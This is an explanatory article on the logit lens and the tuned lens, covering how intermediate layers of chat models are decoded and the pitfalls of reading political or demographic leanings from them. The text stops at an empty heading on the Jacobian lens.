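# The logit lens in chat models: what intermediate layers predict before the answer, and what this shows about political and demographic leanings

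## Chat models, layers and the meaning of a leaning

The logit lens is a method for looking inside a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The model processes its input in a series of steps, called layers, and normally produces a prediction only after the last one. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final decoding step to its state at an earlier layer and produces a list of the words closest to that state. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so most work with it uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

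Some researchers use the logit lens on chat models to look for political and demographic leanings that the replies do not show. A model might answer a question about immigration with a paragraph that takes no side, while its middle layers score *Yes* well above *No*. Whether it is fair to call the middle layers' prediction the model's real opinion depends on how the model produces a reply and on what "leaning" means, since people use the word for at least four different things.

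### From the question to the first token of the reply

Suppose a chat model is asked, "Should the government raise the minimum wage? Answer Yes or No." Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has its own way of splitting text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. *Yes* and *No* usually take one token each, so they are easy to track. For a longer answer, a researcher may have to track only the first token, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does for words that take several, and other words may begin with the same token.

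Before a question reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates the user's words from the assistant's and from the system message, where a developer puts instructions for the whole conversation. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, the model still receives a chat as one sequence of tokens to continue. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same underlying model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong set. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The last token of the finished template is the answer position, where the model predicts the first token of its reply.

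Each token now becomes a vector, a list of (typically) thousands of numbers. The model keeps one such vector for every token position, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a formula for it which, in slightly simpler notation, is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

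Here $h_0$ is the vector that the token starts with, $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the two parts of layer $k$. Attention, which produces $a_k$, brings in information only from the same position and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron, which produces $m_k$, transforms each position on its own. By the middle layers, the stream at the answer position can therefore hold information about the whole question, although the token there is only a marker. Because the stream is a sum, a later layer can counteract an earlier layer's contribution only by adding something that points the other way.

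After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for *Yes*, 3 for *No* and 1 for *There*. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. If the logit for *There* rose to 8 and the other two stayed the same, *There* would get almost 98 per cent, *Yes* 1.8 and *No* 0.7, and the reply would probably begin "There are good arguments on both sides". *Yes* would still be 2.7 times as probable as *No*, because that ratio depends only on the difference between their logits. So even the model's final output probabilities can contain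 a leaning that readers of the reply won't see.

The software picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. It then appends that token to the input and runs the model again to get the next one.

Some chat models complicate this by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Their templates often have a separate field for it, so the first token the model generates may begin the reasoning and have nothing to do with *Yes* or *No*. Researchers can avoid this by writing the start of the reply themselves, such as "My answer is", and letting the model continue, which Hugging Face calls prefilling. This is a problem for researchers who want to know why the model gives neutral replies, because it can no longer open with *There*, as those replies usually do.

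### Two meanings of "early"

A reply of 100 tokens from a model with 32 layers involves 3,200 states, one for each layer at each position. Lincroft and colleagues lay out the states for a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token position and a column for each layer. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) covers generated text, with the 256 most probable tokens at every layer for every position in the reply. "Early" can mean an early layer or an early position, and the two are easy to confuse.

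An early layer runs before the model has finished computing the next token. If *Yes* scores high at layer 20 of 32 but the model then writes *There*, the user never sees the *Yes*. An early token in the reply appears only after all 32 layers have run, and the model then takes it in as input for everything that follows. If a model writes "Yes" and then hedges for three paragraphs, it has answered early in the text, but that alone doesn't show at which layer *Yes* became the top prediction.

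Researchers can apply the logit lens across layers at any one position in the text. They usually choose the answer position, because the lens predicts the next word at whichever position they pick. At the word "minimum" in the example question, it gives candidates for the next word of the question, such as *wage*, rather than for the answer. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026), for example, uses multiple-choice questions with four options. At the answer position, it ranks the logits of the four option tokens from 1 to 4 at each layer.

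### How a chat model comes to sound neutral

To build a chat model, developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. That text includes op-eds, party manifestos and forum arguments, and a good predictor has to be able to continue all of them. If a user asks a base model about the minimum wage, it may well produce another question or a rant instead of an answer. The developers then train the model further on conversations formatted with a chat template, until it answers as an assistant. They often add reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of replies they want.

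Chat model training can reward political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has trained its Claude models to have since early 2024. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without expressing a personal opinion. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, compares this restraint to the manners of professionals who deal with the public. It also makes balanced treatment of controversial topics a default, which a business that builds on Claude can switch off, for instance to generate one-sided material for debate practice. Outsiders cannot run a logit lens on Claude, because Anthropic does not release the model. But the documents show that a neutral reply can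 be a trained way of answering, and a model could answer this way whether or not its intermediate layers lean politically.

A chat model that gives a balanced answer to a contested question may have no preference. It may have learned that replies to such questions begin with "There are good arguments on both sides", while its scores for *Yes* and *No* vary with the question's wording. Alternatively, its activations may represent considerations for and against that roughly cancel out. Or the model may have a preference that later layers suppress, so that *Yes* scores high at an intermediate layer but not at the end. This last pattern is called late suppression, a term that describes how the score changes across layers and doesn't imply any intention to hide something.

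It is hard to tell from a single question whether a model has balanced preferences or none, since both leave *Yes* and *No* close together. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) raises the same difficulty for ordinary questionnaires. It hypothesises that the smallest models will often score near the centre of the Political Compass, a test that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, because their answers depend only weakly on the content of the propositions. Such a score would not reflect centrist views. Repeating a question in many wordings ought to help, because a balanced model should stay near the middle while the answers of a model with no preference should vary with the phrasing. Adding a strong argument for one side should move the balanced model in a predictable direction.

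### What "the model leans left" can mean

Someone who says that a chat model leans left at a middle layer may mean only that the model can describe left-wing views. Any competent chat model can do this, and can describe right-wing views too. Anthropic wants Claude to pass the Ideological Turing Test, which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. A model that passes must represent left-wing arguments somewhere in its activations. When left-wing words appear at a middle layer, they may reflect only this ability, particularly if the prompt mentions the left or asks for left-wing arguments.

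Recognition is a different capacity, the ability to tell which side a text or a user is on. Researchers usually look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on a model's activations to predict a label such as party. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model relies on that information, which may be left over from earlier processing. Recognition may also shape a reply without any preference on the model's part. A chat model that recognizes a conservative user and adjusts its tone is responding to the user's politics, not necessarily expressing a leaning of its own.

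The stronger claim, which most people have in mind, is that the model internally favours one side's answer, whoever is asking. If this tilt is consistent over many questions, the model has a latent leaning, whether or not its replies ever show it. The set has to include questions where *Yes* is the left-wing answer and others where *No* is, or else a general tilt towards *Yes* will look like a political leaning. A logit scores how well a token fits as the next one, so in a chat model a high score for *Yes* may reflect the replies that people who write in the user's style tend to get. Calling this a preference is convenient shorthand, but the score alone doesn't show that the model holds a conviction.

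Finally, the speaker may mean that the preference changes what the model writes. A high score at a middle layer does not establish this. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model does rely on may never appear as a top-ranked token. To test the claim, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation during a run and checking whether the output changes. In the usual textbook case, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copying an activation from the first run into the second. If the model now answers *Paris* instead of *Rome*, that activation was enough to change the answer.

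It is harder to say what change in the output would indicate a political leaning, because slanted writing need not contain an opinion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores replies on five kinds of bias. Only one is the model presenting political views as its own. The others are dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing to engage without good reason. A reply could avoid *Yes* and *No* and still give the case for a higher minimum wage three paragraphs and the case against it one. Such a slant would not prove an internal preference, since an instruction in the system message could also produce it. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

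The same distinctions apply to demographic stereotypes. A model may have learned that people associate pilots with men, it may infer from a user's messages that she is probably a woman, and it may score *he* above *she* after "The pilot said that", at an intermediate layer or at the last one. That tilt may or may not affect what it writes, such as career advice. How to interpret the tilt depends a good deal on the prompt. At a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran for philosophy graduate students, one participant looked for gendered stereotypes in the intermediate layers with the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". The first three pairs each match a male word with its female counterpart, so a word like *stewardess* at a middle layer could come from the model completing the pattern with a stereotype it has learned about. "The pilot said that" sets up no such pattern,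 but a model that has simply learned from its training text that most pilots are men would also favour *he*.

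## How the logit lens is computed

To apply the logit lens to the minimum-wage question, a researcher runs the model on the finished chat template, saves the residual stream at the answer position after every layer and decodes each saved vector. For layer $\ell$ the formula is

$$\hat{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts $W_U$ on the right instead of the left, but the calculation is the same.

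### What each part of the formula does

The logit of *Yes* is the dot product of the normalised vector and the row for *Yes* in the unembedding matrix, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The logit is high when the vector points in roughly the same direction as the row. This calculation needs no training, and Goswami and Bompilwar (2024), in *Lenses*, contrast it with linear probes for that reason. A researcher who uses probes has to choose the labels in advance and train a new probe for each layer. The logit lens gives every token in the vocabulary a logit, so the top token may be a word that nobody thought to look for.

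The normalisation gives every vector a standard size. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the typical size of its entries:

$$\mathrm{norm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i} h_i^2}}$$

The vector has $d$ entries, and $g$ contains a learned weight for each. Real models also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm, the older version used in GPT-2, first subtracts the average of the entries and adds a learned offset at the end. The lens includes normalisation because the unembedding matrix receives only normalised vectors during training. Without it, a vector ten times as long would give logits ten times as large, and softmax would turn a mild preference into near certainty.

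At the last layer, $h_\ell$ is the vector that the model decodes, so the formula reproduces the model's output probabilities. If a researcher's code gives different probabilities, it probably leaves out the normalisation or contains a similar mistake.

At earlier layers the lens answers a hypothetical question. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the model's real output in terms of an intermediate state. With $u_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds and $L$ for the number of layers, it is

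$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' contributions to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the resulting scores "pseudo-logits" because they are the model's prediction only under that assumption. A score of 60 per cent for *Yes* at layer 20 of 32 means that the model would give *Yes* a probability of 60 per cent if the last twelve layers added nothing. But those layers always add something, and ordinary training only rewards the prediction after layer 32. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for some models, so they developed the tuned lens.

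### A small example

Suppose a model has only two numbers in its residual stream and three tokens in its vocabulary. In the unembedding matrix, the row for *yes* is (1, 0), the row for *no* is (0, 1) and the row for *it* is (0.5, 0.5). The example leaves out the normalisation to keep the arithmetic short.

After an intermediate layer, the state is (2, 1). The logit for *yes* is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. In the same way, *no* gets 1 and *it* gets 1.5. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 51 per cent for *yes*, 19 for *no* and 31 for *it* (the total is 101 because of rounding).

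A later layer adds (−1, 2), which makes the state (1, 3). The logits become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities about 9, 67 and 24 per cent. If this is the last layer, the model will most likely write "no", although "yes" was well ahead before.

This is a small example of late suppression, but the numbers alone don't show why the later layer added (−1, 2). It might have counteracted a preference, or it might have processed a "not" in the question that earlier layers had not, in which case the earlier *yes* came from an unfinished calculation.

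A token's logit can rise while its probability falls. The logit of *it* rose from 1.5 to 2, but its probability fell from 31 to 24 per cent because the logit of *no* rose more.

Normalisation stops the length of a state from affecting the result. In the same example, (20, 10) points in the same direction as (2, 1), so RMSNorm gives identical results for both. Without it, (20, 10) would give *yes* a probability of more than 99 per cent.

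### Five ways to report a result

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so nobody looks at the full list of probabilities for every layer. Researchers usually report one of five summaries. For the example, they come out as follows:

| Measure | State (2, 1) | Final state (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | *yes* | *no* |
| Rank of *yes* | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of *yes* | 51% | 9% |
| Logit difference, *yes* minus *no* | +1 | −2 |
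| KL divergence from the final output | 0.64 | 0 |

The top token is the easiest measure to understand. According to Lincroft and colleagues, heatmaps of lens results usually print it in each cell and colour the cell by a number such as the token's probability. But a heatmap of top tokens would never show *Yes* if it came second to a filler word at every layer. The rank of *Yes*, its place when all tokens are sorted by logit, would show this. However, a token can rank 20th out of 50,000 and still have a negligible probability.

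Probability has the opposite weakness because it depends on every other token, as the earlier example with *There* shows. The reported probability of *Yes* also depends on whether the researcher calculates it over all tokens or only over the listed answers.

The logit difference compares two answers directly. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), a study of how language models respond to damage, uses it for prompts where the model has to choose between two names, and notes that the correct name can lose some of its advantage without falling behind the other. The gap between *Yes* and *No* can likewise shrink without reversing. This is probably the best of the five measures for a leaning between two answers, provided that both are serious candidates. If the logits are 2 for *Yes*, 1 for *No* and 15 for another token, the difference compares two replies that the model would almost never give.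 Reporting the rank or probability as well would reveal this.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. For the final output $p$ and the lens's result $q$ at some layer, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It helps show how soon a model's prediction settles, but it does not show which answer is more likely. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because its value depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, swapping them changes it from 0.64 to 0.71.

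### Giving credit to single layers

Because the residual stream is a sum, each final logit is one too. If $r_{\text{yes}}$ is the row for *yes* in the unembedding matrix, $h_0$ is the token's starting vector (its embedding) and the normalisation is again left out, the logit of *yes* is

$$z_{\text{yes}} = r_{\text{yes}}\cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} r_{\text{yes}}\cdot u_k$$

Each term is one layer's direct contribution. In the example, the later layer contributed −1 to *yes*, +2 to *no* and +0.5 to *it*. Researchers call measuring these contributions direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens. It shows how much each layer changes the running total that the lens gives.

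The steps can be smaller than a layer. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output. That output is a weighted sum over earlier positions in the text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to divide the logit of the first reply token between two parts of the prompt. A similar calculation could estimate how much of the score for *Yes* comes directly from the sentence in which a user mentions being a conservative, but it would miss any influence that passed through other positions.

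The normalisation makes this less exact, because its divisor depends on the whole final vector and so no layer's contribution is independent of the others. The usual solution is to save the divisor from the actual run and apply it to every component, so that the contributions add up to the true logits. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) does this in a study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Van Duijn and colleagues instead give a formula that normalises each layer's output separately. This makes small contributions look as large as big ones, and the results no longer add up to the total.

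Even with a fixed divisor, attribution does not measure how the output would change if a component were removed, because removing it would also change the divisor. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measured the difference in a GPT-2 model by comparing each attention head's attribution with the change in the output when the head's contribution is subtracted from the final vector and the normalisation is recalculated. On average, the attributions were off by about half the size of the true effect. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) repeated its lens-based results with a method that handles the normalisation properly, and the results differed only in magnitude. Together, the two studies suggest that attribution is better at finding which components favour an answer than at measuring how strongly they do so.

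The divisor can also make it look as if a late layer suppressed an answer. Suppose a late layer adds a large vector unrelated to *Yes* or *No*. The stream gets longer, so the normalisation divides everything in it by a larger number. The logit difference between *Yes* and *No* then shrinks, although no layer has added anything against *Yes*. In a model with RMSNorm, this effect alone cannot put *No* ahead. A researcher who sees the lead of *Yes* shrink without disappearing should check for this effect before concluding that a layer suppressed the answer.

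Even a layer that does lower the score of *Yes* may have no connection with politics. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, note that information stays in the residual stream until a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some components mainly delete information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports such deletion in a four-layer model and shows that it can make attributions misleading. If layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of *Yes* and layer 9 subtracts 3, the attributions show a large positive effect for layer 5 and a large negative effect for layer 9, though layer 9 may only have been deleting information that later layers no longer needed.

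*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes another ordinary cause, copy-suppression heads. When the model is already predicting a word that appears in the prompt, these heads attend to that word and lower its logit. A prompt that ends with "Answer Yes or No" contains both candidate answers, so these heads could well lower *Yes* on any topic. Asking non-political questions in the same format would show how much of the drop is specific to politics.

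Finally, components influence each other. In Chinchilla, one component affected the answer mostly through the heads that add the correct letter rather than directly. Attribution would underrate a component like that. It can overrate others, because when researchers remove a component, the remaining ones often compensate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) therefore pairs attribution with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

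### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

nostalgebraist's original post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), applied the lens to GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. The largest version had 48 layers, 1,600 numbers per vector and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It used the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors back into logits. If this matrix worked as a dictionary at both ends of the model, the author wondered, would it also give sensible results in the middle?

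The post's main example was a passage from the abstract of the paper on GPT-3, the next model in the series. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense. Shallow guesses followed, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses that the last layers refined. Not every token went through all three phases. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate layer favoured "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", and later layers switched to the correct "oregressive". Later layers do not always correct an earlier mistake. After "model with 175", the middle layers favoured *million* and the final prediction was a comma, but the correct word was *billion*. The final top token was usually near the top of the ranking by the middle layers.

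Another example tested copying. The text said that when people say "plasma" they sometimes mean a state of matter, and then began a second sentence with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted *plasma* as the next word, but at that position the lens showed almost no sign of the word until the very last layers, where it reached the top. To copy the word, the model must have kept some representation of it from the first sentence. The same could happen with a political answer, so the absence of *Yes* from the middle layers is weak evidence that the model has no leaning towards it.

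GPT-2 preserves more of its input than the post's original plots suggested. Measured by KL divergence from the final output, the distribution jumped sharply after the first layer and then approached the output smoothly, so nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once and works with predictions from then on. A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence is not a distance, so a state can move much closer to the output without moving equally far from the input. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead, the jump was still there but far smaller. Input tokens often kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000, and the first *plasma* stayed especially prominent. Another commenter thought the remaining jump was natural, because the embedding reflects a single word and the first layer brings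 in the rest of the text.

nostalgebraist was not quite the first to decode intermediate layers this way. A commenter later pointed to a paper on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, that had used essentially the same technique a few months before.

### Why it works, and what it leaves out

It is not obvious that the logit lens should work. nostalgebraist points out that a model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while each layer rotated the vectors arbitrarily. No information would be lost, but the unembedding matrix would turn the intermediate states into gibberish.

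The post gives two reasons why real models don't do this. One is the residual connections, through which each layer adds to the stream. Whatever layer 5 adds will reach the unembedding matrix unless something counteracts it, which favours representing predictions in the same way throughout the layers. The other is weight decay, a common part of training that penalises large weights in proportion to their squares. One weight of 10 adds 100 units of penalty, while ten weights of 1 add only 10 in total. Spreading a change over many layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty, so the model's prediction tends to change gradually.

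This explanation is plausible, but it describes only a tendency, and nostalgebraist noticed that it does not account for the sudden jump after the first layer. The residual connections can also carry information unrelated to the next token. According to Elhage and colleagues, the embedding and unembedding matrices interact mostly with a fairly small fraction of the dimensions in the stream. Layers can use the other dimensions to pass information to each other, and this information will barely affect the lens.

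nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" for this reason, since the method extracts one kind of information and the activations probably contain others. For political questions, this caveat is at least as important as any technical problem. A model might represent that the user sounds conservative, or that the topic is controversial, in a form that never resembles a word the model is about to write. The lens could miss both.

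### Choosing the position and the tokens

With a chat model, a researcher also has to decide which tokens count as the answer and where to apply the formula, usually at the answer position. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) classifies replies such as refusals and thanks by the probabilities of their first token. For models that reason before they answer, it inserts an empty reasoning section and looks at the next token. This makes the model answer without reasoning, so the result may differ from what it would say after reasoning.

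Sometimes the answer comes later in the reply. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies models that describe the activations of other models, for instance by naming a secret word. These models usually answer with a set sentence, so the researchers use the token after its opening quotation mark. If a reply departs from this sentence, they use whichever of the first 50 tokens gives the target word its highest probability. This is reasonable for finding a word that could appear anywhere, but it would be risky for comparing *Yes* with *No*. Taking the highest of 50 probabilities inflates the result for any word, so a fair comparison would have to search for both answers in the same way.

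Most vocabularies contain several versions of a word, which complicates the choice of token. In Qwen3-8B, a chat model from Alibaba, *leaf* with a space in front is a different token from *leaf* without one. The version with the space fits in the middle of a sentence, and the version without it fits after an opening quotation mark.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) shows how much the choice of answer token can matter. The study gave 15 models multiple-choice questions that ended in "Answer:" and took the most probable option letter as the model's choice. It compared scores using the bare letters with scores using the letters preceded by a space. Llama 3.1 has different tokens for the two forms. On a standard test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5 per cent with the bare letters and 63.9 with the space. The largest difference, for Qwen 2.5 72B on a different test, was more than 11 points.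 The top-ranked model also changed, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the bare letters to Qwen 2.5 72B with the space. On the general-knowledge test, the effect was smaller for the chat models, between 0.3 and 1.5 points.

All of these figures come from the final output, and the effect may differ at intermediate layers. *Mind the Gap* recommends the token with the space, but only for prompts that end in "Answer:". A chat template usually ends with a marker or a line break, where the token without the space is the natural one. If the researcher prefills "My answer is", the token with the space is natural. Numbered options avoid the problem in Llama 3.1 because its tokeniser always separates the space from the digit, and the study got identical scores either way.

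Counting all versions of each answer, including *yes* and *YES*, is safer. The researchers who worked with Qwen3-8B take the larger of the two probabilities for each word. Adding them seems better for measuring a leaning, because the model can write only one of them next, so the sum is the probability that it writes either. If *Yes* has a probability of 30 per cent without a space and 20 per cent with one, adding gives 50 per cent and taking the larger gives 30. The rule has to be the same for *Yes* and *No*. With the lens, the version with a space may also be more probable at an intermediate layer and the one without at the last layer. A researcher who tracks only one version could mistake this switch for a change of answer.

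The lens works best when the continuation is a single predictable token, as Lincroft and colleagues observed at their workshop. For longer answers, the simplest fix is to reword the question so that the answers are *Yes* and *No* or *A* and *B*. If that isn't possible, two answers may share their first token. For example, if a tokeniser split both "progressive" and "protectionist" after "pro", a high score for *pro* could mean either answer.

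To distinguish *progressive* from other words that begin with *pro*, the researcher can add *pro* to the reply, apply the lens again at that new position, and multiply the two probabilities. If *pro* gets 40 per cent at layer 20 and *gressive* gets 70 per cent at the same layer once *pro* is in place, the whole word gets 28 per cent. Only the first probability is measured before the model has begun its answer. The second is measured with *pro* already in the input, so if few other words begin that way, a high probability for *gressive* may reflect spelling more than politics.

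## Where the logit lens misreads, and the lenses that correct it

In the small example with *yes*, *no* and *it*, the first number of the state stood for *yes* and the second for *no* at every layer. The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer of a real model stores each concept in the direction the concept has at the output. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that a layer can instead store a concept in whatever direction suits the layers that follow, and that only the last few layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

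Suppose that an intermediate layer stores support for *no* in the first number and *yes* in the second, and that a later layer swaps the two. An intermediate state of (1, 3) then becomes a final state of (3, 1). The logit lens gives *no* 67 per cent and *yes* 9 per cent at the intermediate layer, while the final output gives *yes* 67 per cent and *no* 9 per cent. The model never favoured *no*, but a later layer appears to suppress it because the lens decodes the intermediate state with directions that apply only at the end.

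A complete swap is an extreme case. Residual connections favor keeping the same directions across layers, as nostalgebraist argued, and a partial mismatch will more often produce unrelated words than a reversal. But a researcher who tracks only *Yes* and *No* won't see the unrelated words, and may mistake a difference between two meaningless scores for a leaning.

### Failures outside GPT-2

In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens fails on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. He tried an extended version that runs the last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it, but this helped only a little. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21.

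They found a different problem with BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models. In more than half the layers, the lens's top token was often the input token at that position instead of a plausible next word. This is easy to recognise at the answer position, where the input token is only part of the template, but easier to miss elsewhere in the prompt. If a user writes "As a conservative, I think" and the lens shows *conservative* at that word, the model may not have processed the word much yet. The same applies to the name of any party, religion or ethnic group in the prompt.

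Even where the lens gives sensible words, it can favour some of them regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, both under the lens and in the model's final output, and compared the two averages by KL divergence. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the words that the model predicts about a sixteenth of their average probability in the final output, as a geometric mean. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes from one family, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

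Some of the change in the logit lens's predictions between layers comes from the lens's bias shrinking, rather than from the model changing its mind as it gathers evidence. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that others can predict. But anyone who knew the lens's bias could bet against its prediction at an early layer and make money on average.

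This bias matters a lot for words that name parties or groups. Suppose that at layer 20 the logit of *Democrat* is 1.5 above that of *Republican* on questions about tax. If the gap is 1.4 on recipes and football reports, the tax questions account for only 0.1 of the 1.5. Asking more political questions would not reveal this, because the bias is the same each time. With *Yes* and *No*, the researcher can cancel the bias by including questions where *No* is the left-wing answer. Party names always refer to the same side, so they need a baseline from unrelated text. Many of these words also have other common meanings, so *Green*, *Labour*, *black* and *white* can all score high for reasons unrelated to parties or people.

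Belrose and colleagues trace part of the problem to representational drift. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they calculated the covariance matrix of the residual stream, which records how much its values vary and which of them vary together. Layers further apart tended to have less similar matrices, and the final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it. A few dimensions also have extremely high variance in some layers but not in others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance from there on. The logit lens may predict poorly at a layer just because such a dimension is present or missing.

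### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects each layer's state before decoding it:

$$\hat{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ can rotate and stretch the state, which compensates for drift. In the example with the swapped numbers, a matrix that swaps them back would be enough:

$$A_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

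Later layers may also add roughly the same vector to every state, and the model may rely on it. The logit lens leaves this vector out, so the tuned lens adds a learned constant, $b_\ell$, in its place. A matrix multiplication followed by an added constant is called an affine map.

Belrose and colleagues train one such map per layer and leave the model unchanged. Each map starts as the plain logit lens. They then run text through the model and adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's prediction. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. Because the target is the model's own output, training needs no labels and doesn't reward the lens for predicting the text better than the model does.

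They tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters. At every depth, the tuned lens on average gave the actual next token a higher probability than the logit lens did, and its vocabulary bias was much lower. A map trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, but it did worse the more the two layers' covariances differed (the loss in accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with covariance similarity). This supports the idea that drift is one cause of the logit lens's errors. Removing the directions that most affected the tuned lens also tended to change the model's output disproportionately.

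The researchers also tested a chat model, Vicuna 13B, which is the base model LLaMA 13B trained further on conversations. They applied the maps they had trained on LLaMA to Vicuna without adjustment. On assistant conversations, this lens did about as well as one trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text it was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Chat training therefore seems to have left most of the directions in this model unchanged, which would help anyone comparing a chat model with its base model. But Vicuna is from 2023, and current chat models go through far more reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to them.

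A lens trained to match the model's output can miss the intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared three lenses on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), using prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. For one prompt, the model has to work out that the question is about Mars before it can answer *red*. The tuned lens showed *red* from 38 per cent of the way through the layers onwards. The logit lens did show *Mars* and then *red*, but before the 58 per cent point it gave only fragments such as *vah* and *valea*. The team's own method, the Jacobian lens, showed *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*.

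The tuned lens had skipped ahead to the answer because its training rewards it for guessing the output word, and early states contain clues about what kind of word will come. *Mars* did appear at some layers, but it ranked below guesses about the output. In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input.

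This is a serious objection for anyone looking for late suppression. If a chat model opens nearly every reply on abortion or immigration with *There*, a tuned lens trained on its conversations could learn to predict *There* from early signs that the topic is contested. It could then show *There* at layer 15 even if the state also contains a tilt towards *Yes*. Training the lens on general text should reduce this risk, but the lens still learns to match the model's final output. If it shows *Yes* anyway, that is somewhat stronger evidence of a tilt than the same result from the logit lens, because the tuned lens's training favours *There*.

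The tuned lens can also check results from other methods. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for the attention heads that write the answer when a model searches a long document. Their score, like direct logit attribution, ignores the layers between a head and the output, so it might be biased towards late layers. They repeated the analysis with a tuned lens on Gemma-3-27B and found the same band of late layers.

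### The Jacobian lens

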